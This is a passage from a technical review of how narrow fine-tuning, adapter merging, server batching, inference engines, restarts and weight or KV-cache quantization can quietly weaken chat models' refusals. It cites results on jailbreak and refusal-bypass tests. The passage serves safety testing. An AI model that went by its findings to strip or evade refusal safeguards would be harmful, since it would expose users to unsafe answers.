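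Repair experiments support the routing account more directly. Ten refusal examples were enough to bring unsafe answers back to 0% after training on 100 benign examples, and 50 were enough after training on 5,000. Ten examples seem unlikely to teach a model from scratch what counts as harmful.

Other results suggest that the damage is less confined to the last layers than Guo and colleagues propose. Cao and colleagues found that models with weakened refusal began to diverge from the other models between 30% and 69% of the way through the layers. Refusal also weakened in their LoRA runs, which trained only attention weights. Fine-tuning can therefore weaken refusal without changing MLP weights, although the MLPs may pass on damage from earlier parts of the model.

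In Guo and colleagues' experiments, full retraining reduced general knowledge as well as refusal. The released Llama's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 68.6% to 55.0% after 100 examples. With LoRA, the score after 100 examples was 68.2%, and unsafe answers fell from 6.2% to 2.4%. After 5,000 examples, LoRA produced 44.8% unsafe answers with an MMLU score of 65.3%. If a firm trains an adapter on a few thousand examples, its model could stop refusing many unsafe requests while ordinary quality tests show little change, although these experiments used Alpaca, a much broader dataset than a set of tickets.

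The routing and curvature accounts also differ on how much the chat model's initial sensitivity matters. In Springer and colleagues' law, damage grows with this sensitivity, λ. Guo and colleagues found that adding about 10,000 refusal examples made refusal roughly 100 times less sensitive in most layers. But fine-tuning that model on 100 benign examples led to 59.6% unsafe answers, compared with 75.4% for the released model. Low initial sensitivity gave much less protection than the law would suggest, unless the fine-tuning path also curved much more sharply.

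### From weakened refusals to flips

If refusal and compliance compete in the last layers, partial loss of refusal would occur because fine-tuning raises the compliance signal by different amounts for different requests. The model would start to answer those where compliance overtakes refusal. Competition could also explain why two Llama seeds with almost the same separation had compliance rates 25 points apart. If many requests are near a tie, a tiny difference between seeds can change many greedy answers. In the margin model, those requests would also flip often under sampling.

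This remains a hypothesis because the experiments measured how much refusal weakened, not how often answers changed between runs. Cao and colleagues generated one answer per request with greedy decoding. Guo and colleagues averaged results over two seeds and didn't report the difference between them. Springer and colleagues reported average harm scores.

In *Accidental Vulnerability*, Pandey, Simko and colleagues tested something closer to a firm's situation, training LoRA adapters for Llama 3.1 8B on about 500 legal examples, 500 cybersecurity examples and 1,100 engineering examples. Average success across three automated attacks rose from 18.8% to between 20.0% and 21.7%. The scores for individual attacks are all multiples of 1.25 points, which suggests about 80 test prompts, so the largest rise for a single attack, 5 points, would be only four prompts. Changes this small could be due to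 chance.

The success rate of a different attack, run on checkpoints saved every 50 steps, rose and fell without a consistent trend. Refusals could be weakening and recovering during training, or the attack could give noisy results. Repeating the attack several times on one checkpoint would distinguish the two. The attacks also altered the prompts to break refusals, so the results are limited evidence of how the model handles plainly worded requests.

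### Merging adapters and training in sequence

A firm with several adapters may merge them into one, for example by adding a safety adapter to its task adapters. Zhang, You and colleagues (2025) tested this in *LoRI*. They trained separate LoRA adapters for language understanding, maths, programming and safety, using Alpaca examples plus 2,000 safety instructions for the safety adapter. They then merged all four adapters in five ways and measured, among other outcomes, how often the model refused harmful instructions.

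| Adapter | Refusal rate, Llama 3 8B | Refusal rate, Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Safety adapter alone | 91.6% | 91.9% |
| Merged: weighted sum | 84.4% | 75.6% |
| Merged: linear | 79.4% | 76.6% |
| Merged: TIES | 77.8% | 81.9% |
| Merged: magnitude pruning | 74.4% | 80.9% |
| Merged: DARE | 74.1% | 83.4% |

The linear method sums each of the adapters' two thin matrices separately, then multiplies the sums. The last three methods remove some of the adapters' weights before combining them. Every merge lowered the refusal rate by 7 to 18 points. The best method for Llama was the worst for Mistral, and vice versa, so a firm can't use results from one model to choose a merging method for another.

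Interference may not explain the whole loss. The merge summed the adapters with a weight of 0.4 each, so it applied the safety adapter at only 40% of its normal strength. Some refusals could have disappeared even if the other three adapters had had no effect.

Zhang and colleagues also designed adapters that should interfere less. They fixed one of each adapter's two matrices at random values and trained only the other, which makes the changes from different adapters nearly perpendicular. When they combined these adapters in a weighted sum, the refusal rate still fell from 92.8% to 86.6% in Llama and from 94.7% to 83.8% in Mistral. Perpendicular changes still act on the same hidden states, so they can affect the same answer.

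When Zhang and colleagues trained an ordinary LoRA adapter on safety data and then on a task, it also lost much of what it had learned about refusing. The loss was worst after training on the language-understanding data, which had about 170,000 examples. A version that trained only 10% of the weights in the adapter's second matrix kept its refusals best. *SafeAnchor* found a similar loss in a chat model trained on three tasks in a row.

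In these experiments, the refusals came mainly from the safety adapter, which was one of several adapters acting on the model. When a firm merges two task adapters into a chat model, the problem is different because the refusals come from the model's original weights. Aharon, Glazer and Aharon (2026) used this kind of set-up in *Audit Before You Merge*, adding four public adapters to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. At full strength, the merge lowered accuracy by 10.5 points on GSM8K and 18.3 points on a programming test. At half strength, GSM8K accuracy was almost back to the original, but the programming score was still 6.7 points lower. These benchmarks don't measure refusal, so the near-recovery in maths at half strength is not evidence that refusals are intact.

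They also found that some damage came from loading an adapter onto the wrong base model. One public adapter listed for Llama 3.1 had been made for Llama 3, and including it roughly doubled the loss on GSM8K, to 21.7 points. Of 80 randomly chosen public adapters, only 7.5% passed two basic checks: the declared base model matched exactly, and the adapter changed the weights by more than a trivial amount. A firm should run both checks before it tests refusals, or it may blame fine-tuning for damage caused by a mismatched adapter.

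## Serving the same weights under different conditions

Firms often test a fine-tuned model on one setup and deploy it on another, with a different inference engine, more traffic or a newer GPU. These differences don't change the weights, but they can change the model's answers even under greedy decoding, and occasionally turn a refusal into compliance. A tester who compares a model before and after fine-tuning therefore needs to know how many switches between refusal and compliance the serving setup alone can cause.

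### Why server load changes a greedy answer

Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions affects the total. A language model sums thousands of products at every step, and many models run in BF16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits.

Thinking Machines argues that concurrency is not the real cause of varying greedy answers. The common explanation is that thousands of GPU threads finish in an unpredictable order, and the GPU adds up their results in that order. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, gives this explanation. However, multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU gives exactly the same result each time, even though many threads run at once. Some kernels do add results in the order that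 threads finish, but a model normally uses none of them to produce an answer.

The variation comes from batching instead:

1. The server groups requests that arrive at about the same time, so heavy traffic produces larger batches.
2. Kernels divide the work according to the batch size. In a large batch, each GPU core can calculate whole sums by itself. In a small batch some cores would sit idle, so the kernel splits each sum between several cores and then combines the parts.
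3. Splitting a sum changes the order of its additions, and the different rounding shifts the logits slightly.
4. If two tokens are nearly tied, the shift can change which one wins.

Each step is repeatable, and an identical batch gives identical answers. But users can't see or control who else is sending requests, so the results look random to them. The order of additions can also depend on whether the engine processes a long prompt in pieces or reuses saved work from an earlier prompt (prefix caching).

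Thinking Machines gave Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. It got 80 distinct answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. The answers first differed at the 103rd token, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". With batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in the same order at every batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a speed test on Qwen3 8B, the batch-invariant version took 42 seconds to answer 1,000 requests, compared with 26 seconds for the standard engine.

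The experiment used a harmless prompt, so it didn't measure refusals. A refusal usually begins within the first few tokens, where all of these answers were identical. The model could therefore produce eighty different texts without ever changing whether it refuses.

Concurrency can affect which token is chosen in at least one engine, LMDeploy. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) found that when two tokens have exactly equal logits, LMDeploy's choice depends on a race between threads. Exact ties are more common than they sound because 16-bit formats round many nearby values to the same number. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) ran TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, on 100 maths problems in two 16-bit formats, BF16 and FP16. The answers differed on 59 problems, and in 30 of those the top two tokens were exactly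 tied in BF16 where the answers diverged.

### Kadadekar's batching tests

*A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on batching and refusals. It combines four tests, all of which used greedy decoding and none of which involved a model that a customer had fine-tuned.

The first test ran three chat models with 1 to 3 billion parameters at batch sizes from 1 to 32. It covered 31,410 scored answers to two groups of prompts. The safety group contained harmful requests, jailbreak prompts and questions about social bias, so not every safety label is a refusal. The capability group tested knowledge, reasoning and truthfulness. Safety labels changed in 0.51% of cases and capability labels in 0.14%, which suggested that batching affects safety more than capability.

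Kadadekar then reviewed 63 of the changed answers by hand and found that only 17 were real changes in behavior. The other 46 were scoring errors, such as when a model reworded its refusal and the new wording was no longer scored as a refusal. The corrected rate was about 0.16%, or less than one flip in a test of 440 requests. This is close to the 0.14% for capability labels, so much of the apparent difference between the groups may have come from the automatic scorer. Only one person reviewed the answers, so it is unknown how often a second reviewer would have disagreed.

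The second test extended the comparison to 15 models and 127,224 records. Safety labels changed in 0% to 2.39% of cases, depending on the model, and overall about as often as capability labels (a ratio of 0.94). How often the text of a model's answers changed with the batch size predicted its fragility (a correlation of 0.91, with a 95% interval from 0.65 to 0.97), but its alignment method did not. Part of that correlation is automatic, because a label can't change unless the text does. Counting changed texts requires no judge, so a firm could use it as a simple first check. The 15-model figures come from automatic scoring, and if scoring errors were as common as in the first test, the true rates are considerably lower.

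In the third test, Kadadekar varied which other requests shared a batch of eight and found no overall effect on safety, but the test could only have detected a shift of about 4.7 points or more. Kadadekar also confirmed from the server logs that requests had run together in only 22.1% of cases.

The three tests disagree about the direction of the flips:

| Test | Became less safe | Became safer |
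|---|---|---|
| Three small models | 26 | 18 |
| 15 models | 81 | 159 |
| Different requests in the same batch | 28 | 3 |

The split in the first row could easily be due to chance. The other two rows show clear splits in opposite directions, but flips from the same model or prompt aren't independent, so both results are less certain than they look from the counts. Kadadekar concludes that the direction depends on the models tested. A firm therefore can't assume that batching makes its own model either more or less cautious.

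In the fourth test, Kadadekar looked for the cause by taking 55 cases whose labels had changed in the first test and rerunning them on one server, first with standard kernels and then with batch-invariant ones. With standard kernels, 22 of the 55 labels changed again, all on safety prompts, but only 15 of the 22 changed in the same direction as before. With batch-invariant kernels, no labels or texts changed. On this server, then, the recurring flips came from kernels whose results depend on batch size.

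Earlier experiments found more flips under greedy decoding. Kadadekar's most fragile model, at 2.39%, falls within the 1.0% to 4.3% range in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, so the choice of models may explain much of the difference. Larsen counts any change across five answers as a flip and uses three labels instead of two, so those greedy flip rates aren't comparable.

### Other ways to speed up or simplify the arithmetic

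Many servers also use speculative decoding, in which a small draft model proposes several tokens and the main model checks them. This could be a problem if a draft model with weaker refusals influenced the final answer. *Speculative Decoding at Temperature Zero* (Kadadekar, 2026) compared answers from Llama and Qwen models with and without speculative decoding. The text differed in 267 of 2,859 comparisons (9.3%), which Kadadekar attributes to rounding. An automatic safety label changed in only 10 (0.35%).

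Kadadekar also trained a draft model to prefer harmful answers. The main model's 4,006 outputs were identical to those it gave with a normal draft model, because at temperature 0 the main model rejects any proposed token that it wouldn't have chosen on its own. A firm that fine-tunes its main model and keeps the old draft model should therefore get nearly the same answers at temperature 0 as it would without a draft model. The tests didn't cover higher temperatures.

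Changing the number format has a larger effect on the text. When Kadadekar switched from FP16 to BF16, between 36% and 53% of the output changed, byte for byte, but no safety rate moved by more than 3 percentage points. Llama 3.2 3B refused 79% of 100 harmful requests in FP16 and 78% in BF16. More individual responses could have flipped than these rates show, because flips in opposite directions cancel out. Du and colleagues tested six models, only on maths and code, and found that 49% to 100% of greedy answers differed between the two formats.

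Small numerical differences have more chances to change a long answer than a short one. Yuan and colleagues ran four models under 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. In BF16, the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which reasons at length before answering, had a standard deviation of 9.2 points on a set of competition maths problems. For Llama 3.1 8B, which answers directly, it was 1.9 points. Calculating in FP32, a 32-bit format, brought both to zero. The experiments didn't include harmful requests, but if a reasoning model refuses or complies only after thousands of tokens, its refusals may be less stable than those of a model that refuses in its first sentence.

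### Restarting a server and changing its kernels

A server can also give different answers after a restart with the same settings. *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (Blagojevich and Sunderland, 2026) measured this with two models that Cloudflare built to choose one option from a fixed list, for example to classify the intent behind a customer's message. It measured classification decisions, not refusals. The table shows how many of 2,400 decisions changed after a restart. FP8 and NVFP4 are compressed 8-bit and 4-bit versions of the models, and each is compared only with a second start of the same version.

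| Change | 9-billion-parameter model | 27-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Restart, llama.cpp, BF16 | 0 | 0 |
| Restart, vLLM, BF16 | 0 | 4 |
| Restart, vLLM, FP8 | 5 | 0 |
| Restart, vLLM, NVFP4 | 20 | 22 |
| Engine: transformers to llama.cpp | 6 | 16 |
| Engine: transformers to vLLM | 8 | 13 |
| Batch size: 1 to 8 | 8 | 15 |
| Different kernel for some layers | 10 | 14 |

The changes range from 0 to 0.92% of decisions. The llama.cpp server handled one request at a time, so its batches never varied, which probably explains why restarting it changed nothing. The vLLM server had 16 requests in progress at once, so its restart figures include some variation from batching.

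One restart isn't enough to measure this noise. Blagojevich and Sunderland started the larger model's 4-bit version three times. The first start differed from each of the others on 22 decisions, but the second and third differed from each other on only 4. A firm that compared only the second and third starts would have underestimated the noise by a factor of more than five.

The condition in the last row of the table is the easiest to overlook. The transformers library chose one of three kernels depending on which other packages were installed, and the version used didn't log which one it chose. Installing an unrelated package could therefore change some answers with no visible change to the model or its settings.

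Classification resembles the choice between refusing and complying at the first token, since both depend on which of a few options scores highest. But a refusal test also involves labeling the text that follows, and the researchers used only two closely related models on one type of GPU. The 0.92% is not an upper limit, even for classification. In a test by Li and colleagues, which the researchers cite, up to 3.2% of vLLM's decisions changed when the number of simultaneous users rose from one to 64.

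### Switching engines

Switching engines can have a much larger effect if the new engine also changes the prompt or the sampling settings. Pape and colleagues compared five engines with the transformers library on five open-weight models, using greedy decoding, the same GPU and a batch size of one. The largest difference was for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, whose GSM8K accuracy was 78.5% with transformers and 61.9% with Ollama.

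Most of that gap came from two hidden defaults in Ollama. It added an extra marker at the start of the prompt, even when the researchers had already prepared the prompt, and removing the marker raised accuracy by 7.4 points. It also penalized words the model had already used, which suits maths poorly, and turning that off raised accuracy by 11.7 points. Smaller differences remained after these corrections, but none of their causes consistently helped or hurt accuracy.

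Pape and colleagues measured safety in one experiment, testing two models with the adversarial prompts in JailbreakBench and counting how often the attacks succeeded. Llama 3.1 8B resisted almost all of them on every engine. For the DeepSeek model, the success rate varied by 8.9 percentage points between engines. On one engine, attacks succeeded 51.8% of the time against DeepSeek and 2.0% against Llama. A model that complies with about half of the prompts probably has more of them near a tie between complying and refusing, so a small change could flip more of its responses. Pape and colleagues don't say how much of the 8.9 points came from hidden defaults and how much from rounding.

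A wrapper around an inference engine can affect a model's scores as much as the engine itself. Masoudian, Elchafei and colleagues (2026), in *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect*, tested three models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. When they ran the same weights through LangChain, a toolkit for building applications, the engine was the same as in their reference setup but the prompt was handled differently. This shifted Llama 3.2 1B's scores under greedy decoding by an average of 4.9 points. Switching the engine to vLLM barely affected Llama but shifted Qwen2.5 1.5B's scores by 2.5 points.

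When each framework ran with its default settings, the choice of framework accounted for roughly 39% of the variation in scores, and random sampling and differing defaults accounted for the rest. Masoudian and colleagues measured factual knowledge and social bias and included no harmful requests, but their results still matter for refusals, because refusals also depend on the prompt's format. When Budathoki and colleagues removed the chat template, compliance rose in every model they tested on SORRY-Bench, whether or not it had been fine-tuned. A new engine that formats prompts slightly differently could therefore weaken refusals more than rounding differences would.

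### Upgrades, new hardware and the date

An engine upgrade can change kernels, defaults and prompt handling all at once. Versions also change quickly. Kliukovkin (2026), in *How Are Multi-Adapter LLM Serving Systems Evaluated?*, reviewed 62 systems for serving many adapters and found prototypes built on versions of vLLM from 0.1.3 to 0.30. Over that period, vLLM went from no support for multiple adapters to built-in support. No published test seems to compare the same model's refusals before and after an engine upgrade, so the engine comparisons are the nearest substitute.

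Switching to a new type of GPU can also change a model's answers, even with batch-invariant kernels. In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) used software to search for the fastest kernel settings on three types of Nvidia GPU. The search gave the same settings on all three for only 3 of 9 matrix shapes. Repeating it on one GPU gave different settings for 1 of the 9, because several settings were almost equally fast. They then wrote kernels with fixed settings, which gave identical results on all three GPUs for the matrix multiplications they tested. They measured answers to maths and science questions, not refusals.

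They also found a cause unrelated to arithmetic. Llama 3.2's chat template normally inserts the current date into the system prompt. When a test ran past midnight, the prompt changed, and the share of answers that differed between GPUs rose by up to 37.6 percentage points. This could explain why a model refuses a request on Monday and answers an identically worded one on Tuesday, even with greedy decoding and no other users.

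### Changes at a provider

A firm that uses a hosted model can't see most of these changes. In September 2025, Anthropic published a postmortem of three faults that had made Claude's answers worse over the previous weeks. The first sent some requests to servers meant for longer inputs. The second, a configuration error, put stray characters from other languages into some answers. The third, a compiler bug, sometimes dropped the most probable token from consideration.

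The postmortem covered the general quality of answers and gave no refusal rates. The third fault could make a refusal disappear without any change to the weights. If the most probable token is the "I" that begins a refusal and the server drops it, the response must begin with another token, which could start a helpful answer. It is not known whether this happened.

Pape and colleagues tested only engines that they ran themselves, but they note that a provider can change the model version, engine, hardware or batching without notice. They recommend recording the date and exact model name, and treating the result as valid only for that time. Some providers return a system fingerprint, a code that identifies the current set-up, which can help a firm tell whether something changed between two tests. Without this code, a firm can't tell whether sampling, the provider's server or an update caused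 a hosted fine-tuned model to start answering requests it used to refuse.

### Merged and separately loaded adapters

A firm that has trained a LoRA adapter must also choose how to serve it. One option is to merge the adapter into the original weights before serving. The other is to keep it separate and add its effect during each calculation. If W is an original weight matrix, B and A are the adapter's two matrices and *x* is the input, the two options are:

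(W + BA)x (merged)

Wx + BAx (separate)

As Kliukovkin explains, a merged adapter adds no work per token but needs its own full copy of the model. Adapters kept separate can share one copy of the model, and the server can process requests for different adapters in the same batch.

Merged and separate adapters give the same output in exact arithmetic, but rounding can make them differ. Merging usually means storing W + BA in the same 16-bit format as W. In BF16, if the adapter changes a weight by less than about 0.2% of its value, the sum rounds back to the original weight. A separate adapter keeps those small changes. The loss should be worst for adapters trained briefly or at a low learning rate, since most of their changes are small.

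*Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) provides the clearest measurement, using adapters trained to make models ignore misleading hints in multiple-choice questions. Merging an adapter into the model and loading it separately produced the same answer between 92.4% and 99.1% of the time. Only 3 of 51 trained models met the study's standard for agreement. The researchers first chose their training settings using merged models. When they repeated the selection with separate adapters, two of the ten choices changed.

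At the low end of that range, 7.6% of answers changed, far more than the 0.92% in Blagojevich and Sunderland's worst case. The tasks and models differ, so the comparison is rough, but merging may change more answers than restarting a server or switching engines. *BYOD* (2026) found only small differences between the merged and separate versions of one diffusion language model, and its measurements were too imprecise to show that merging caused them.

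Neither study measured refusals. If the same thing happens with refusals, whether they increase or decrease would depend on what the small changes did. Losing some of the changes from a support-ticket adapter might restore some of the original model's refusals, while losing some from a safety adapter might weaken them. A firm that tests a merged model but serves the adapter separately has therefore not tested the model its customers use.

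You can't tell from the engine's name which form someone tested. Of the 27 papers in Kliukovkin's review that compared their system with "vLLM", 17 used its built-in support for separate adapters, 6 merged the adapters into the weights, and the rest used other arrangements. A few papers tested more than one arrangement.

### Does fine-tuning make a model more sensitive to the server?

No published experiment appears to have given the same harmful requests to a model before and after narrow fine-tuning, under several serving conditions each time. Under the margin model, serving changes flip only greedy answers that are close to a tie, so they should cause more flips after fine-tuning if it moves more requests close to a tie.

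A rough calculation shows how large the effect might be. Du and colleagues found that changing the number format typically shifted each of TinyLlama's logits by about 0.026. If these errors are independent, the difference between two logits would typically shift by about 0.04. Suppose a model's margins on harmful requests are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 3. If the average margin is 6, about 0.06% of requests would flip under a disturbance of this size. If fine-tuning lowers the average to 0, about 0.4% would flip, or seven times as many.

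But the same fine-tuning would raise greedy compliance from about 2% to 50%. On these assumptions, rounding in the server would add very little to the damage, and a firm would notice the loss of refusals long before the extra flips. The calculation covers only the first token and uses a disturbance measured in one small model. It also excludes larger changes, such as a missing template, an extra marker or a merged adapter that has lost part of its training.

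The DeepSeek result is the closest available evidence. DeepSeek made that model by fine-tuning a Qwen model on answers from its larger R1 model. The fine-tuned model's resistance to attacks depended on the engine far more than Llama's did, as one would expect if weakened refusals are more sensitive to serving conditions. However, the fine-tuning was extensive and unrelated to a narrow customer task, and Pape and colleagues didn't test the original Qwen model. DeepSeek's model may have been sensitive for other reasons, including its long reasoning.

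## Compressing the fine-tuned model before release

Compressing a model changes its weights, unlike changing the server. Firms often test a fine-tuned model and then ship a quantized version of it. A model with 8 billion weights takes up 16 GB at 16 bits per weight and about 4.5 GB at 4 bits, including the format's scale factors.

A 4-bit number can take only 16 values. One common method splits the weights into groups of 64, spaces 16 allowed values evenly between each group's smallest and largest weight, and rounds every weight to the nearest allowed value. If a group runs from −0.08 to 0.07, the allowed values are 0.01 apart, and a weight of 0.0234 becomes 0.02. Eight bits allow 256 values, which makes the gaps 17 times smaller.

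In *The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship*, Ferrara (2026) describes developers' usual mistake of testing the full-precision model and assuming, mostly without checking, that the results also apply to the compressed copy.

### Flips and rate shifts at 8 and 4 bits

Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, compared three small chat models with 8-bit and 4-bit copies of themselves. None of the models had been fine-tuned by a customer. The main tests used greedy decoding, and rerunning the same weights gave identical text every time, so the server did not cause any flips.

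The first test gave each model 562 harmful requests, using a known method of bypassing refusals. For many requests, this method leaves the model about equally likely to refuse or comply.

| Compared with the original | Qwen2.5 3B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels changed, 8-bit copy | 9.6% | 10.1% | 3.0% |
| Rate shift, 8-bit copy | +0.7 points | −1.2 points | −1.2 points |
| Labels changed, 4-bit copy | 18.0% | 18.5% | 8.0% |
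| Rate shift, 4-bit copy | +6.2 points | 0.0 points | −1.6 points |

None of the 8-bit copies showed a statistically significant change in refusal rate, even though up to a tenth of the labels changed. In Llama's 4-bit copy, 18.5% of labels changed, but the refusal rate stayed the same. When Kaya sampled the original Llama twice at temperature 0.7, the two runs disagreed on 18.9% of requests. A firm that finds many changed labels after quantization therefore hasn't shown that its model refuses less.

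Qwen2.5's 4-bit copy complied more than the uncompressed model. Of the 101 requests whose label changed, 68 changed to harmful and 33 to safe. Its answers to the same request also varied more under sampling, with the average variance of the label rising from 0.075 to 0.103. Llama's average variance rose only from 0.091 to 0.101, which could be due to chance.

The results differed on 400 jailbreak prompts that Kaya had held back for a final test. Llama's compliance rate fell 10.3 points from 45.0% when it was compressed to 4 bits, while neither Qwen model's rate changed significantly. Llama also refused more harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak (15.2%, up from 9.5%), so it hadn't become better at recognizing harm.

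Most users don't try to bypass refusals. When the 562 requests were sent without the bypass, Qwen2.5's compliance rose from 1.6% to 4.3% after compression to 4 bits, Llama's fell from 6.4% to 4.4%, and Qwen3's barely changed. Only Qwen2.5's change was significant after correction for multiple tests. The compressed Qwen2.5 answered more than twice as many plainly harmful requests as the uncompressed version, although the rise of 2.7 points is small.

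### Reversing and shuffling the rounding error

Two explanations are plausible for why one model complied more and another less. Any disturbance of this size might push a given model in the same direction, or the direction might depend on the particular rounding errors.

To find out, Kaya calculated the rounding error E, the 4-bit weights minus the originals, and added altered versions of it to the full-precision models. The reversed version is −E. The shuffled versions rearrange the errors within each group of 64 weights, and the random versions replace them with noise of the same size. The table gives the shift in compliance, in points, for the two models that had moved.

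| Error added | Qwen2.5 3B, bypass test | Llama 3.2 3B, jailbreak prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Real error | +4.8 | −10.7 |
| Reversed | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Shuffled, three versions | +2.7, −1.8, +0.9 | −7.3, −1.0, −6.0 |
| Random, three versions | +2.0, +1.1, −2.5 | +6.5, +0.3, +0.8 |
| Half the real error | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| Twice the real error | +10.7 | −17.8 |

The shifts from the shuffled and random versions of the error averaged close to zero (+0.4 and −1.1 points). If any disturbance of this size had the same effect, these versions would have shifted each model in the same direction as the real error. Reversing the real error reversed the estimated shift, and scaling it changed the shift roughly in proportion.

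A simple approximation explains this pattern. When the added error is *a* times E, the margin on a request changes by about

Δm ≈ a × (g · E)

where *g* lists how quickly the margin changes with each weight. Reversing E changes the sign of Δm, doubling E doubles it, and random errors cancel out over many draws. A single draw needn't cancel, though. One random version raised Llama's compliance by 6.5 points, so a disturbance this large can move a model several points either way.

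The evidence is less clear for Llama. Its shuffled versions shifted by an average of −4.8 points, nearly half the real shift. Neither model's reversed version had a significant effect by itself. With only six random or shuffled versions per model, the average effect of a random disturbance is uncertain.

The half-size error matters most in practice. It hardly changed how well Llama predicted ordinary harmless answers, but compliance still fell by 5.8 points. A firm that checks only whether compression made the text less fluent could miss a shift of that size.

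### Quality scores and lost refusals

Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, tested whether quality scores can replace a refusal test. The audit covered 51 combinations of model and number format, using six models with up to 7 billion parameters. It included the GGUF formats that many people run on laptops, as well as AWQ and GPTQ, two 4-bit methods that use sample text to choose the stored values.

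In nine of the 45 compressed builds, refusals fell by at least 10 points while quality improved or dropped by no more than 2 points. Seven of these were among the 11 AWQ and GPTQ builds. The table shows five of the nine, with quality measured by BERTScore, which compares a model's text with a reference answer.

| Build | Change in quality | Change in refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, GPTQ | +8.5 points | −68.2 points |
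| Phi-2, GPTQ | +3.2 points | −55.5 points |
| Llama 3.2 3B, AWQ | −0.8 points | −22.7 points |
| Mistral 7B, GPTQ | −0.3 points | −12.3 points |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Q2_K | +2.4 points | −12.3 points |

Kadadekar paired every quality score with every safety score, 36 pairs in all. In every pair, the two scores rose and fell together in some models and moved in opposite directions in others. A firm therefore can't use the relationship it finds in one model to infer another model's safety from its quality scores.

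Refusal wording was a better warning sign. In the builds that lost refusals, the remaining refusals tended to begin in more varied ways. A score based on this and three similar features flagged all nine dangerous builds and one borderline case, and cleared 23 of the 45. But Kadadekar designed the score on the same builds, so it may work less well on others.

Both studies are fairly reassuring about Q4_K_M, a popular 4-bit GGUF format. Kadadekar found that it changed judged refusal rates by at most 2.7 points across six models. Kaya tested it on Qwen2.5 3B and Llama 3.2 3B, where compliance shifted by −1.2 and +2.5 points, neither significant.

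Q4_K_M is a sensible default, but a model compressed with it still needs testing. One of the six Q4_K_M builds failed Kadadekar's wider checks, which also covered truthfulness, bias and jailbreaks. In Kaya's tests, the format changed 15.8% and 11.5% of labels, even though the changes nearly cancelled out.

The two studies got conflicting results for AWQ and GPTQ on Llama 3.2 3B. Kadadekar found that refusals fell by more than 20 points with both methods. In Kaya's jailbreak test, the AWQ copy's compliance didn't change significantly and the GPTQ copy's fell by 5.2 points. The studies used different prompts, judges and quantization software. If the direction of a shift depends on the exact rounding errors, two copies with the same label can behave differently, and a firm can learn little about its own AWQ copy from a published test of someone else's.

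Averages over several models can also hide large changes in individual ones. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) reports that, pooled over all models, the refusal rate on harmless requests was 18.6% at 16 bits and 19.1% at 4 bits. But the rate rose by 22.4 percentage points in Qwen2.5 0.5B and fell by 15.2 in Qwen2.5 1.5B. No change at 8 bits was significant.

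Other results support testing refusals directly. In *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026), Qwen2.5 7B refused 37.3% of harmful medical requests at 16 bits and 30.7% at 4 bits, although it lost less accuracy on medical exam questions than any other model tested. *Jagged Robustness* (2026) found that compliance with SORRY-Bench requests rose at 4 bits while instruction-following scores stayed high.

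### Compressing the key-value cache

A firm can also save memory by compressing the KV cache, which leaves the weights unchanged. A model uses all the earlier tokens to generate each new one. For each earlier token, the cache stores two lists of numbers at every layer, called the key and the value, so the model doesn't have to recalculate them. The key helps determine how much attention the token gets, and the value holds the information it contributes. Because the cache can take up most of the memory in long conversations, many serving engines can store it in fewer bits.

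Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026), in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, compressed the KV caches of eleven chat models without changing the weights. They used 520 harmful requests and greedy decoding. The table gives the share of each model's original refusals that became compliance.

| Bits in the cache | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2.7% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
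| 4 | 15.2% | 0.8% | 90.3% |
| 3 | 17.1% | 1.7% | 80.6% |
| 2 | 80.2% | 58.1% | 80.2% |

In Xu and colleagues' tests, Mistral's overall refusal rate fell only from 63.1% to 61.9% at 4 bits, which means that about 50 requests flipped to compliance and 44 flipped to refusal. So 18% of requests flipped while the refusal rate moved by about one point, much like Llama's 4-bit copy in Kaya's bypass test. Xu and colleagues present this as a silent loss of safety because Mistral's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose by only 3%, but they count only the flips to compliance. Mistral did lose safety at 2 bits, where it refused only 17.7% of requests.

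Almost any quality check would catch Qwen2.5's failure at 4 bits, because its perplexity rose from 6.5 to about 45,000. By contrast, Llama's perplexity rose from 6.4 to 31.0 at 3 bits, and its refusals increased slightly.

Refusal loss is easier to miss with the 8-bit cache formats that real servers offer. In vLLM, Qwen2.5 lost 30.3% of its refusals with one 8-bit floating-point cache and 7.1% with another, compared with 0.2% with the simulated 8-bit cache. The two vLLM formats use some of their bits to cover a wide range of values, which leaves fewer for precision. An 8-bit cache therefore can't be assumed to preserve refusals as well as 8-bit weights do.

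Xu and colleagues attribute the damage to very large numbers at a few positions in the key and value lists. When many positions share one scale, these large numbers widen the gaps between allowed values, so rounding erases detail in the small numbers. Keeping the first two layers' cache at full precision cut Qwen2.5's flips at 4 bits from 90.3% to 1.9% and used 7% more memory. The same change did little for Gemma 2 9B at 2 bits, reducing flips only from 92.0% to 79.2%.

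### Running fewer experts

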